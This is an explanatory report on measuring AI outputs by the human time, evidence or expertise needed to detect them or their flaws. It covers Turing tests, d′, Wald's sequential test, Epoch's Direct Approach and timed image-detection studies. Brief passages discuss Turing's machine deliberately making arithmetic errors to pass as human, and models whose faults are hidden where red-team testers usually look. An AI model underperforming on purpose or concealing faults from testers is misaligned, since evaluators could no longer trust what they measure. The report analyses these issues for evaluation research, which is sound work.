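# Human time, effort and expertise as a measure of AI outputs

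## What is being measured, and in what units

Most tests of an AI system count what the system gets right. A smaller group measures the time, evidence or expertise a person needs to tell an AI output from a human one, or a flawed output from a sound one, at a stated accuracy. This report calls that quantity discrimination effort. Part of its appeal is that time has no upper limit, unlike an exam score, which stops at 100%.

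Suppose most people recognise a picture from one image generator as artificial after a one-second glance. A picture from a second generator passes for a photograph at a glance, and only someone who studies it for twenty seconds notices that the guitar strings hang slack. It is natural to call the second generator better, and to put a number on how much better. Longer viewing does expose some actual AI-generated images. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues, 2025) reports one that 44% of viewers recognised after one second and 82% after twenty. The paper also defines photorealism by such results, so a picture counts as less photorealistic the more often people recognise it as AI-generated.

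### Origin and flaws

Those viewers judged whether a machine had made what they saw. A programmer reviewing AI-written code already knows that a machine wrote it, and wants to know whether it works. In generated photographs the two questions nearly coincide, because a mistake such as an extra finger also shows that a machine made the image. In other kinds of output, identifying the origin and finding mistakes are separate tasks.

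Arithmetic is the oldest example of the difference between seeming human and performing well. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed the "imitation game", now usually called the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden computer and must say which is which. Turing considered the objection that the interrogator could set sums, and the machine would be "unmasked because of its deadly accuracy". He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. One specimen answer in his paper comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is out by a hundred. Deliberate errors like this would make a calculator harder to distinguish from a person, but worse at arithmetic.

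Something similar happens with chatbots. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) asked interrogators to explain their verdicts, and explanations that cited a lack of knowledge were among the most accurate. The witness who did not know something "that any AI should know" tended to be the human. The opposite case is at least as common in ordinary use. A reader may need two seconds to see that a chatbot wrote a literature review but an afternoon to find out that one of its references does not exist, so the time it takes to recognize AI writing does not indicate how long it takes to check it.

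### The measures

The measures in use differ mostly in who stops the clock.

| Measure | What it records | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure time | How long the experimenter lets a judge see or read an item | The experimenter |
| Response time | How long a judge chooses to take before answering | The judge |
| Conversation length | Minutes or messages exchanged before a verdict | The experimenter or the judge |
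| Search time | How long a person takes to find an input on which a system fails | A failure, or the end of the budget |
| Checking time | How long a person takes to decide whether a given output is acceptable | The checker, or a deadline |
| Level of expertise | The least trained group that can do the task | No clock |

Exposure time and response time are both measured in seconds per item, but the experimenter controls only exposure time. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) describes a test in which users could take as long as they liked. They averaged 7.33 seconds per image and got about 54% right, and slow answers were more accurate than fast ones. This doesn't show that users who answered quickly would have done better by taking longer, because careful people may both look longer and notice more, and some images may contain clues that take time to find while others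 contain none.

A conversation's length in minutes can be a poor guide to its length in messages. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a Harvard blog post about a chatbot contest that year, reports one contest judge's estimate that a judge might manage only four or five exchanges with each partner, because the five-minute limit covered two simultaneous chats and the system was slow.

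A search for a failure may never succeed. If a tester gives up after forty hours without finding one, the result is a censored time, meaning that the true figure is more than forty hours by an unknown amount. Checking always ends, but a reviewer who approves a page in one minute may have found it clear or may have skimmed it. Checking time therefore needs to be reported with the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong or flawed outputs that the reviewer passes as good.

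A time is worth reporting only with an accuracy criterion, the share of judgements that must be correct for the time to count. Without one, a judge could answer instantly by guessing and, where half the items are fake, still be right about half of them. *HYPE* (2019), a benchmark for image generators, builds the criterion into its procedure. A program flashes pictures at a judge and shortens or lengthens the flash according to the judge's answers, in steps meant to settle where the judge is right 75% of the time. The exposure at which it settles is the judge's threshold. With a criterion of 90%, the same judge would presumably need longer for the same pictures.

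A generator's detection time also depends on who is judging. *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* compared ordinary participants with super-recognisers, people who are exceptionally good at recognising faces. The super-recognisers flagged 41% of the synthetic faces, while the two ordinary groups flagged 30% and 31%.

A measurement of human time also needs a human comparison. In *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), interrogators could talk for as long as they wanted. Against a language model they took about 14 minutes on average, and 97% of them identified it. When they had to tell a man posing as a woman from a real woman, they took about 24 minutes and 43% were right, which is no better than guessing. The second game gives a baseline for judging whether 14 minutes is long. The times mean little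 without the accuracy figures, since interrogators were less accurate in the game that took longer. For the time a reviewer spends checking AI-written code, the equivalent comparison would be the time the same reviewer needs to check a colleague's code of similar length and difficulty.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Psychologists use signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence, to handle a weakness in percentages of correct answers. If a judge's task is to spot AI, a hit is calling an AI item "AI" and a false alarm is calling a human item "AI". If the task is to spot flaws, a hit is rejecting a flawed output and a false alarm is rejecting a sound one. The false acceptance rate is the share of flawed outputs that the judge accepts, or one minus the hit rate.

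A judge can raise the hit rate without getting better at detecting AI outputs, by saying "AI" more often. The tendency to favour one answer regardless of the item is called response bias. Participants in the experiment by Kamali and colleagues initially called 63% of images fake, though this tendency weakened after a few images. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on the Turing test, Turing remarked in 1952 that jurors might declare every hidden player a machine to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled by one. Incentives also affect the bias. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that an observer can adjust how much evidence to require before saying "yes" according to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. A safety reviewer who will take the blame for any missed fault has good reason to reject more work, including work that is sound.

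Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well a judge separates the two kinds of item apart from any such leaning:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, in standard deviations. A proportion of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1 and 16% gives about −1.

Suppose Ana and Ben each see 100 generated pictures and 100 photographs. Ana calls 80 of the generated pictures and 40 of the photographs fake, so her d′ is z(0.80) − z(0.40) = 0.84 + 0.25, or about 1.1. Ben calls 80 of each fake, so his d′ is zero. If a study showed them only the generated pictures, both would score 80% and seem equally good at spotting fakes.

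Averaging the scores on both kinds of item helps, but it does not remove the bias. The entry on signal detection theory in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science works through two people in a memory test, each with a d′ of about 2. One has no bias and scores 84% correct. The other says "yes" too readily, with a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 50%, and scores 74%. Under a 75% criterion the first passes comfortably and the second just fails, although they separate the items equally well. In a timed experiment the second person would appear to need more time, when all they need is a different threshold for saying "yes". (For an unbiased judge, 75% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35.)

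The super-recognisers look less impressive on this scale. Their average d′ was 0.02, so they called real and synthetic faces synthetic about equally often. The ordinary groups scored near −0.5, so they called the real faces synthetic more often.

The formula needs a correction at the extremes, because a hit rate of 100% makes z infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses a common correction, adding 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of trials, and does the same for false alarms. It also excludes "not sure" answers from d′. This is defensible, but judges likely gave those answers when they found the task hardest, so the resulting d′ may overstate how well they did.

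### The capability claim and the safety claim

People draw two conclusions from figures of this kind. The first, the capability claim, is that a model is more capable the more effort people need to catch it out. This seems obvious for the generators above but doubtful for Turing's arithmetic example, at least when judges are trying to tell whether the work came from a human or a machine, because the machine that adds errors takes longer to recognise and does worse work. Imitating human error convincingly is itself a capability, but it isn't useful in accounting software.

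The number can also reflect the skill of the people who select the outputs, and not just the model's capability. Kamali and colleagues chose their 450 generated images from more than 3,000. Viewers found the chosen images more realistic than 84% of unselected images made from the same prompts, so some of the difficulty came from the selection.

The safety claim concerns failures, and the same result can fit two opposite readings of it. Suppose testers needed one hour last year to make a chatbot give dangerous instructions, and need forty hours with this year's version. The developer may have removed most of the faults, leaving a more robust system in which the remaining ones are rare. Or training may have removed faults only where testers usually look, in which case the remaining ones are better hidden and an attacker with different habits may find one in an afternoon.

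The same ambiguity arises when judges try to tell whether a person or a model wrote a text. They may fail because human and machine text no longer differ, or because they can't detect a difference that remains. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations in *Beyond pass or fail*. They showed people pairs of short answers to questions about a story, one written by a person and one by a model. When the task was to pick the model's answer, human d′ fell from 1.36 for GPT-4 to 0.77 for GPT-5. When it was to pick the person's answer, d′ fell from 1.10 to 0.27. Yet a simple statistical model using features such as length, typing errors and punctuation still sorted GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% accuracy, down from 98.3% for GPT-4. GPT-5, acting as the judge, reached a d′ of about 2. The texts had become somewhat more alike, but most of the information needed to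 tell them apart remained.

A second, stronger judge could in principle do the same job for the safety claim. If a new team or a better tool quickly finds faults that the first testers missed, those faults were hidden. But the analogy has a serious gap, because Zhao and colleagues knew who had written every answer, whereas nobody has a list of a system's undiscovered faults. If the second judge also finds nothing, the faults could be either absent or still hidden.

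### Turing's five minutes

The first well-known figure for discrimination effort is a forecast in Turing's 1950 paper. He predicted that in about fifty years, computers would play the imitation game so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes of questioning. The figure is well formed because it specifies a time, an accuracy and a group of judges. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing makes the human comparison by asking whether the interrogator will be wrong as often with a computer as when a man imitates a woman.

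Scholars dispute whether Turing meant his forecast as a pass mark. Warwick and Shah (2016), in *The Importance of a Human Viewpoint on Computer Natural Language Capabilities*, treat it as one, and list 30% wrong identifications as the criterion for the three-player game. They analyse the 2014 contest at the Royal Society in London, which used that criterion and had 150 paired conversations of exactly five minutes. Warwick and Shah describe five minutes as an adequate starting point for the technology of the day, to be raised later.

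Temtsin and colleagues call this a misinterpretation. The Harvard blog post's author in effect agrees, holding that a machine passes only when judges do no better than chance, and that Turing was predicting success at a much easier test. According to the post, one could argue that ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turned the user's statements into questions, had already met the easier standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* also separates the test from the prediction, and treats the percentage, the time and the number of exchanges as adjustable.

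Turing's text favours this second camp. He introduces the figure as a belief about the future and never says the game must last five minutes or any other length. In 1952 he said it would be at least 100 years before a machine passed the unrestricted test. Unless he had become much more pessimistic in two years, his fifty-year forecast was about something easier.

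## How much evidence a judge needs, and what response time shows in theory

Turing's forecast specified both a length of time and an accuracy. Statistical theory connects the two through the amount of evidence that each word or picture provides about its source. The statistician Abraham Wald worked out the main result in the 1940s, for inspectors who examine items one at a time and want to stop as soon as they have seen enough.

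### Adding up the evidence

Suppose a coin toss decides whether a person or a model writes a text, and a judge reads it one word at a time. If the model uses "moreover" three times as often as people do, reading "moreover" triples the odds that the model is the writer. The judge needs only this ratio, not the two frequencies themselves, as Liu (2024) points out in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test*.

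The ratios from successive words multiply, so the judge can add their logarithms to keep a running total. The total starts at zero because the coin toss made the odds even. It rises with evidence for the model and falls with evidence for a person. A judge who wants confidence γ stops when the total is ln(γ/(1−γ)) above or below zero. For 90% confidence the odds are 9 to 1, so this distance is ln 9, or about 2.2.

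The average amount of reading follows in three steps.

1. When the judge stops, the total is close to the correct bound with probability γ and close to the wrong bound with probability 1−γ. Counted towards the truth, its average is (2γ−1) · ln(γ/(1−γ)).
2. Each sample moves the total towards the truth by some average amount. This amount is the KL divergence between the two sources, written D.
3. Wald proved that the average total at stopping equals the average number of samples times the average movement per sample.

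Dividing gives

average number of samples ≈ (2γ − 1) · ln(γ/(1 − γ)) / D

For language models the samples are tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Liu counts about 0.85 words to a token). D is measured in nats, the unit of evidence when logarithms are natural. If D is 0.01 nats per token, a token shifts the odds by about 1% on average, and a judge who wants 90% confidence needs about 0.8 × 2.2 / 0.01 = 176 tokens, or roughly 150 words. The same judge needs 55 tokens with a criterion of 75% and about 450 with 99%, so the choice of criterion alone can change a figure for discrimination effort eightfold. Halving D doubles each of these token counts.

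These figures are averages for an ideal judge who knows exactly how likely each source is to produce each word. Single readings vary a lot because the total evidence rises and falls before it reaches a bound.

The derivation also assumes that the total doesn't overshoot the bound by much. *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) objects that this assumption fails when a model is nearly perfect but has a rare, obvious tell, such as a badly drawn hand. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* gives an extreme example, a hypothetical model that never writes the letter z. A single z would prove that a person wrote the text, so for human text D is infinite and the formula gives a reading time of zero. But fewer than one in a thousand letters in English text is a z, so even an ideal judge would have to read more than a thousand letters on average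 to find one. If the model wrote the text, the judge would need to read about 3,000 letters without a z to be 90% sure of that.

### From training loss to k-performance

In *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) of Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI, turned Wald's result into a forecasting method. They define the k-performance of a model as the average number of samples a given judge needs to reliably distinguish it from a human expert. Their example is a chess program with a k-performance of 250 moves relative to a grandmaster. Most games end well before move 250, so the grandmaster could seldom identify the program from one game, and Barnett and Besiroglu infer that it plays about as well as a grandmaster or better.

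Their method, which they call the Direct Approach, doesn't require anyone to play the game. It takes D from the model's training loss, a number that developers record anyway. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for every token in a long text, take the negative logarithm of each probability and average them. The result, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, has two parts:

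loss = entropy of human text + KL divergence between human text and the model

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, since people continue "I really like" in many ways. D is the loss minus this entropy.

Barnett and Besiroglu then use the scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law. A scaling law describes an observed regularity in how loss falls as developers use larger models and more data. In Liu's version, D is about 1070 / C^0.154, where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Because the exponent is so small, doubling the length over which a judge can't identify the model takes about 90 times the computing.

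Calculating D by subtraction is error-prone when the model is good. The Chinchilla law's estimate of the entropy is 1.69 nats per token, and Liu notes that it has no error bars. A 1% error in that estimate would be 0.017 nats, which is more than D itself in the 176-token example. Other methods don't give a precise value for the entropy either. In 1951, the information theorist Claude Shannon asked people to guess the next letter of a text, and bounded the entropy of English between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character.

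The loss also measures how unlikely human text is under the model, whereas a judge reading the model's text needs to know how unlikely that text would be coming from a person. Liu treats the two measures as equal when the model is close to human, which is reasonable for small differences spread over many words. For the model without a z, however, the first is infinite and the second is tiny.

### The slowdown factor

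No person knows the exact probability of every word, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide each step of the judge's running total by a constant, the human slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, the judge needs about 8,800 tokens instead of 176, the length of a long magazine article.

Nobody has measured the constant well. Barnett and Besiroglu polled Epoch's staff and got a distribution with a 15th percentile of 9.85 and an 85th percentile of 289. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an online version of the forecast, uses a median of 53.1 and describes the constant as perhaps the most subjective of all its inputs, for lack of reliable data. Because the exponent in the scaling law is small, moving from the staff's 15th percentile to their 85th changes the computing needed for a given k-performance by a factor of about three billion.

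Barnett and Besiroglu also treat two interpretations of the constant as interchangeable. A judge might give every clue too little weight, or might notice only one clue in fifty and weigh it correctly. The total moves by the same amount on average in both cases, but the accuracy differs. The judge who notices one clue in fifty reads about 8,800 tokens and is right 90% of the time. The judge who gives every clue a fiftieth of its proper weight reads about 11,000 and is almost never wrong, because the evidence is overwhelming by the time this judge claims 90% confidence. This second judge is underconfident and could decide faster by learning to trust the evidence. *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* raises a similar objection and suggests adding an error rate, since people also misread which way some clues point.

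Barnett and Besiroglu propose an experiment to measure the factor. Volunteers would press a key to reveal a text one word at a time and signal when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model wrote it. They would be rewarded for speed and for accuracy that matches their stated confidence, and they would practise until they were good at the task. The researchers would then divide the number of words the volunteers needed by the number an ideal judge needs. Repeating this with several models would show whether the factor is constant.

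No one appears to have published results from this test. Liu found a problem with the design. The ideal judge's score depends on how likely a person is to write a given phrase, and nobody can look that up for a phrase that has never occurred before. He suggests replacing the person and the model with two language models, or with one model at two settings of randomness, so that the experimenter can calculate both probabilities exactly. But this would measure how well people tell machine-written texts apart, and they may be better or worse at recognising other people's writing.

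With no experiment to draw on, Liu roughly estimated the slowdown factor from "Human or Not?", a 2023 online game in which players chatted for two minutes and then guessed whether their partner was a person. He took 30 to 50 tokens per conversation and 60% to 70% correct guesses, which gave 0.01 to 0.03 nats of evidence per token. The scaling law implies that an ideal judge of GPT-4 would gain 0.14 nats per token, which puts the slowdown factor between 5 and 14. That is well below the Epoch median, but Liu's calculation leaves out the term (2γ−1). This term is close to 1 at high confidence but only 0.2 to 0.4 at 60% to 70% accuracy, so including it raises the estimate to between 12 and 86. Even the corrected estimate is unreliable, because the game used several models and stopped everyone at two minutes whether or not they were ready to guess. Its bots also played characters, which the scaling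 law for plain text prediction doesn't cover.

### How the forecast has fared

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to know when a model could write scientific papers that an expert couldn't tell from a scientist's. They reasoned that such a model could automate research and would be transformative, meaning its effect would be comparable to the industrial revolution's. The model would need a k-performance of about the length of a paper, which Epoch AI puts at 5,600 tokens on average, with a wide margin on both sides. They estimated the date from the computing this would require and guesses about investment, hardware and algorithms.

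*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* reports that the model's default settings in May 2023 gave a 70% chance of transformative AI by 2050 and a median year of 2036. A year later, Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* reported a median of 2033. Epoch AI's page now gives a 57% chance by 2030 and a median of 2029. A log on the page lists a corrected bug, revised estimates of investment and algorithmic progress, and an adjustment that lowers the requirement because the method gives an upper bound. None of these revisions came from measuring how well people recognise machine text.

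*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* took some of the model's inputs from a forecasting tournament. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' inputs and 65% with the experts'. When asked for the probability directly, the same groups had given much lower figures of 3.75% and 16%.

The forecast's median is 2029, so it's too early to score. It gave a 10% chance by 2025, and that didn't happen, as one would expect nine times in ten. A more useful test is whether ability has tracked how well models imitate human text, and there is new evidence on this. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, which gives the losses of the company's base models, models that have learned only to predict text. All the losses were measured on the same held-out code. This removes the problem with the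 entropy, which is the same for every model and cancels when one loss is subtracted from another. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards.

Yet models became much more capable during the years when their loss fell slowly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, and concludes that OpenAI's gains from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from later stages of training. Ivanov finds the same tendency in 19 open-weight models. He estimates that, at equal loss, scores on a broad index of capabilities rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as those of the best public models overall. This doesn't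 refute Barnett and Besiroglu, who offered the compute needed for imitation as an upper limit on the compute needed for ability. But because models can become much more capable without becoming much better imitators, the limit is less informative about when the ability will arrive.

### Does indistinguishability imply competence?

The Direct Approach rests on a principle that Barnett and Besiroglu state as "indistinguishability implies competence" and compare to the idea behind Turing's game.

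1. Human experts do the task to a certain standard.
2. If the model did it worse, its output would differ from theirs.
3. A good enough judge with enough samples would detect the difference.
4. The judge has had enough samples and detects none.
5. So the model does the task at least as well as the experts.

For an ideal judge this is close to a proof, provided that the samples show everything that matters about the work. In science they may not, because a paper only describes an experiment, and invented measurements can read exactly like real ones. The statistics behind the Direct Approach also assume that the patterns of human language stay the same throughout, and *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* questions whether this holds for a text that reports a novel finding.

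With a human judge the third premise becomes much weaker, and the slowdown factor shows by how much. If a judge has the median factor of 53 and needs just over one average paper to reach 90% confidence, the model passes on most single papers. But D is then about 0.017 nats per token, and an ideal judge would collect about 93 nats from the same paper, which amounts to odds of roughly 10^40 to 1. The model's paper therefore differs from a scientist's in a great many ways that the human judge has missed. K-performance does not distinguish between differences that are all matters of punctuation and rhythm and differences that include a wrong sign in an equation or a reference that doesn't exist.

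A worse judge also makes the model look better. A higher slowdown factor lowers the amount of computing at which the method declares a model competent, and if the judge guessed at random, the method would rate every model as an expert. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore require the judge to be a trained expert, who may have tools and unlimited time. The principle is sound to the extent that the judge is that good, and it applies only weakly to someone who has no training in the field and reads for five minutes.

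A low k-performance is no evidence of incompetence, as Barnett and Besiroglu say themselves, because a program can be very good at Go and play in a way that no human would. Turing's calculator is a simpler example.

Modern chatbots are more like the Go program than a pure imitator. After a base model has learned to predict text, developers train it further with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people prefer or that a program can verify. This training does not reward the model for preserving the spelling mistakes and digressions of human writing. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. A k-performance calculated from it therefore describes the base model rather than the chatbot the public uses. Zhao and colleagues tested the finished product and found that simple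 features such as length and punctuation still revealed which answers were GPT-5's.

An older objection to the principle comes from the philosopher Ned Block, who in 1981 imagined a machine that looks up its replies in a table containing a sensible response to everything a judge could say in a conversation of limited length. It converses as well as the people who filled in the table, so no judge could tell it from a person, but Block held that it had no more intelligence than a toaster. The example challenges the machine's intelligence, not its competence, since it converses well within the time limit. But it does undermine the inference people usually want to make from good performance on the test to good performance elsewhere, because the machine has no replies stored for anything said after the limit.

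The computer scientist Stuart Shieber replied in 2007 that a long enough conversation rules out the table, because its size grows exponentially with the number of characters the judge may type. If the entropy of English is one bit per character, which is within Shannon's range, there are about 2^300 sensible things a judge could type in 300 characters. That is around 10^90, while the observable universe has roughly 10^80 atoms. A physical machine that keeps passing for more than a few sentences must therefore produce its replies in some more compact way. Shieber's argument is a good reason to prefer longer tests, and one of the few that doesn't depend on how tired or clever the judge is. But it supports only a minimum length, because once a conversation is too long for any table, another hour adds no further evidence against one. The argument also doesn't identify the compact method, which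 could still be a poor guide to the model's behaviour on unfamiliar problems.

### Judges who choose when to stop

Wald's judge knows how much evidence each sample carries and keeps sampling until reaching a chosen accuracy. People in experiments rarely know how much evidence a sample carries or how accurate they have become. In self-paced Turing tests, or when reading a news article at their own pace to say whether a machine wrote it, judges stop when they feel ready.

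Psychologists describe such decisions with the drift-diffusion model, which Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978 for experiments on memory. The judge's evidence starts at zero and wanders at random, with noise of a fixed size (one unit here). It also drifts towards the correct answer at an average rate v. The judge answers when the evidence reaches +a or −a. The drift v is high when the item is easy or the judge is skilled. The bound a is high when the judge is patient. The model gives

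accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

mean time = (a/v) · tanh(av)

where tanh is a function that roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large.

| Item and judge | Drift v | Bound a | Accuracy | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy item, ordinary judge | 1 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| Hard item, ordinary judge | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.0 |
| Hard item, very patient judge | 0.1 | 10 | 88% | 76 |
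| Easy item, patient judge | 1 | 2 | 98% | 1.9 |

When the item becomes ten times harder, as measured by v, the ordinary judge spends only about 30% longer on it and accuracy falls almost to chance. To stay at 88%, the judge would have to spend a hundred times as long. This need for more time can't be inferred from the time an ordinary judge takes, because for a fixed bound that time never exceeds a², however hard the item is. Even with almost no drift, noise carries the evidence to one bound or the other. The patient judge takes almost twice as long over the easy item as the ordinary judge takes over the hard one. A self-chosen time therefore depends on both difficulty and patience, and the two can't be separated from the time alone.

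The diffusion model uses the same mathematics as Wald's test. A bound of a corresponds to log-odds of 2av, and the KL divergence per unit of time is 2v². Substituting these into Wald's formula gives exactly the mean time above. But Wald's judge holds accuracy constant and takes longer on harder items, while the judge in the diffusion model holds the amount of evidence constant and is less accurate on harder items.

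If an experimenter reports accuracy (p) and mean time (t) together, it's possible to recover the drift:

v² = (2p − 1) · ln(p/(1 − p)) / (2t)

The users who took 7.33 seconds per image were right about 54% of the time. Under the model, judges with the same drift would need 43 times as long, or a little over five minutes per image, to be right 75% of the time. The two times give very different measures of how hard the images were, and only the second is tied to a set level of accuracy.

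The five minutes shouldn't be taken literally, because the calculation assumes that evidence keeps arriving at the same rate. A still picture contains a limited amount, and some pictures may have no visible flaw. Judges would never reach 75% accuracy on those, however long they looked. Accuracies near 50% also make v hard to estimate. After 100 answers the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so 54% could easily be chance. Response times also include reading the item and pressing the button, which take up most of the total for a long text. People may also accept less evidence as they get bored, in which case they guess quickly on a hopeless item and the short response time makes it look easy.

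### Response times and human preferences

Researchers have put response times to good use in one setting, training models on human preferences. Developers often do this by showing people two answers and asking which is better. The choice alone shows which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. In 2024 Shen Li and colleagues added the time each person took, using a version of the drift-diffusion model in which v stands for the strength of the preference. In simulations on three sets of human data, choices and times together identified preferences faster than choices alone. In 2025 Ayush Sawarni and colleagues extended the approach to reward models, which predict human ratings during training.

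Response time adds information mainly when preferences are strong. In the formulas, with a at 1, raising v from 3 to 5 changes the share of people choosing the better answer from 99.8% to almost exactly 100%, a difference too small to measure with a few hundred choices. The mean time falls from 0.33 to 0.20, which is easy to measure. But as v drops from 0.3 towards zero, the mean time rises only from 0.97 to 1.0. The method that works for preferences therefore works least well for models whose outputs people can barely tell apart.

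Response time also depends on patience and distraction. A labeller who stops to answer the phone will look undecided, and one who is paid by the item and clicks quickly will seem to hold strong opinions. Estimating a separate bound for each person removes part of this error, but it can't correct for changes in a person's patience as they work.

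## Experiments that limit viewing or reading time

When the experimenter sets the exposure time, the measurement doesn't depend on how long the judge is willing to look or read. The experimenter can either adjust the time to hold accuracy constant, which gives a score in seconds, or choose several exposure times and compare accuracy at each.

### A score in milliseconds

*HYPE*, which a Stanford team built in 2019, adjusts the viewing time and appears to be the first benchmark for image generators to use a time as its score. Thirty paid online workers, who had first passed an untimed test, judged each model. After a short countdown, a picture appeared for half a second, followed by four scrambled images, called masks, for 30 milliseconds each. The masks prevented an afterimage that would have let the judge keep examining the picture after it disappeared. The judge then answered "real" or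 "fake" and immediately learned whether the answer was right.

An adaptive staircase, which adjusts the length of later flashes according to the judge's answers, kept the flashes between 100 and 1,000 milliseconds. Each judge completed three blocks of 150 pictures, half of them generated. The program took the most frequent flash length in each block and averaged the three lengths. More blocks would have made the average steadier but tired the judges more.

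The flash length settles where increases and decreases balance. If each mistake adds 30 milliseconds and each correct answer removes 10, they balance at three correct answers per mistake, which is the 75% accuracy that *HYPE* aims for. But the paper says the flash lengthens by 10 milliseconds and shortens by 30. With those steps, and with the flash shortened only after three correct answers in a row, judges would settle at about 63% accuracy. Either the paper contains an error or its thresholds correspond to an easier criterion than the one it states.

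The team also ran a version with no time limit, which simply counts mistakes on 50 real and 50 generated pictures.

| Generator and type of face | Timed threshold | Mistakes with no time limit |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN with truncation, large faces | 363 ms | 27.6% |
| StyleGAN without truncation, large faces | 241 ms | 19.0% |
| StyleGAN with truncation, small faces | 439 ms | 50.7% |
| ProGAN, small faces | 364 ms | 40.3% |
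| BEGAN, small faces | about 100 ms | 10.0% |
| WGAN-GP, small faces | about 100 ms | 3.8% |

Truncation means sampling only from the more typical faces a network can produce, which reduces both variety and failures. The first two rows therefore describe the same trained network, and the 122-millisecond difference between them comes entirely from how the team sampled its output.

The main weakness of the timed score is that it can't separate models whose pictures judges recognise as fake even at the shortest viewing time. That minimum was 100 milliseconds, because the team didn't trust web browsers to display anything shorter. BEGAN and WGAN-GP both scored the minimum, although judges with unlimited time made more than twice as many mistakes on one as on the other. The untimed version otherwise ranked the models in the same order, took each judge ten minutes instead of an hour, and cost about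 $60 per model instead of $360. The team used only the untimed version for its second experiment, on pictures of objects.

The small StyleGAN faces raise a different problem, because judges with no time limit did no better than chance on them. No exposure time should therefore have let judges reach 75% accuracy, and the staircase should have climbed towards its upper limit. Yet the average threshold was 439 milliseconds. Judges in the timed version saw 450 pictures rather than 100, with feedback after each, so they may have learned to spot the fakes. The figure can be used to rank StyleGAN above ProGAN, but it's hard to believe as the time a person needs to recognise these faces as fake.

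### Images shown for one to twenty seconds

Kamali and colleagues compared accuracy across exposure times they chose in advance. They ran a public website where anyone could try to spot AI-generated images. In the main phase, from February to June 2024, 37,568 people gave about 540,000 answers on 599 images, of which 149 were photographs and 450 came from the generators Midjourney, Firefly and Stable Diffusion. After a visitor's first five images, the site randomly assigned each new image a display time of one, five, ten or twenty seconds, or no limit. Visitors saw the limit first and then clicked to reveal the image.

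| Display time | AI images identified | Photographs identified | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% | 1.17 |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% | 1.48 |
| 10 seconds | 80% | about 77% | about 1.6 |
| 20 seconds | 82% | about 77% | about 1.65 |

At one second, the hit rate is 72% and the false-alarm rate is 28%, so d′ is 0.58 + 0.58, or about 1.17. The last two values of d′ are calculated by assuming that accuracy on photographs stays constant after levelling off at five seconds.

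Because the site assigned the times at random, the extra time itself must have caused the improvement. Growing suspicion doesn't explain it, because people who merely called more images fake the longer they looked would have made more mistakes on photographs. The two curves probably separate after five seconds because a longer look can reveal a sixth finger in a generated image, while a photograph seldom contains anything that proves it genuine.

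Twenty times the viewing time raised d′ by less than 50%, and removing the limit did not raise accuracy on AI images above its twenty-second level. If evidence had kept arriving at a constant rate, d′ would have grown with the square root of the viewing time, reaching 2.6 at five seconds and 5.2 at twenty, when viewers would make almost no mistakes. An average viewer seems to get most of what they can from one of these images in the first second.

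With an accuracy criterion of 75%, the threshold for this set of images is between one and five seconds. With a criterion of 85% there is no threshold, because accuracy over both kinds of image has levelled off at about 80% by twenty seconds. The gap between the 75% threshold and the 363 milliseconds for StyleGAN does not establish that generators became several times better in five years, because the judges, the pictures and the way researchers chose the pictures all differed.

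The averages hide large differences between images. Kamali and colleagues report that accuracy was at or below chance for 43% of the AI images at one second. That share fell to 17% at twenty seconds and was still 17% with no time limit. They describe accuracy on these images sometimes as "below random chance" and sometimes as "consistent with random guessing". The second is more plausible, because if accuracy had been below 50% on 43% of the images, it would have had to average almost 90% on the rest to produce the overall figure of 72%.

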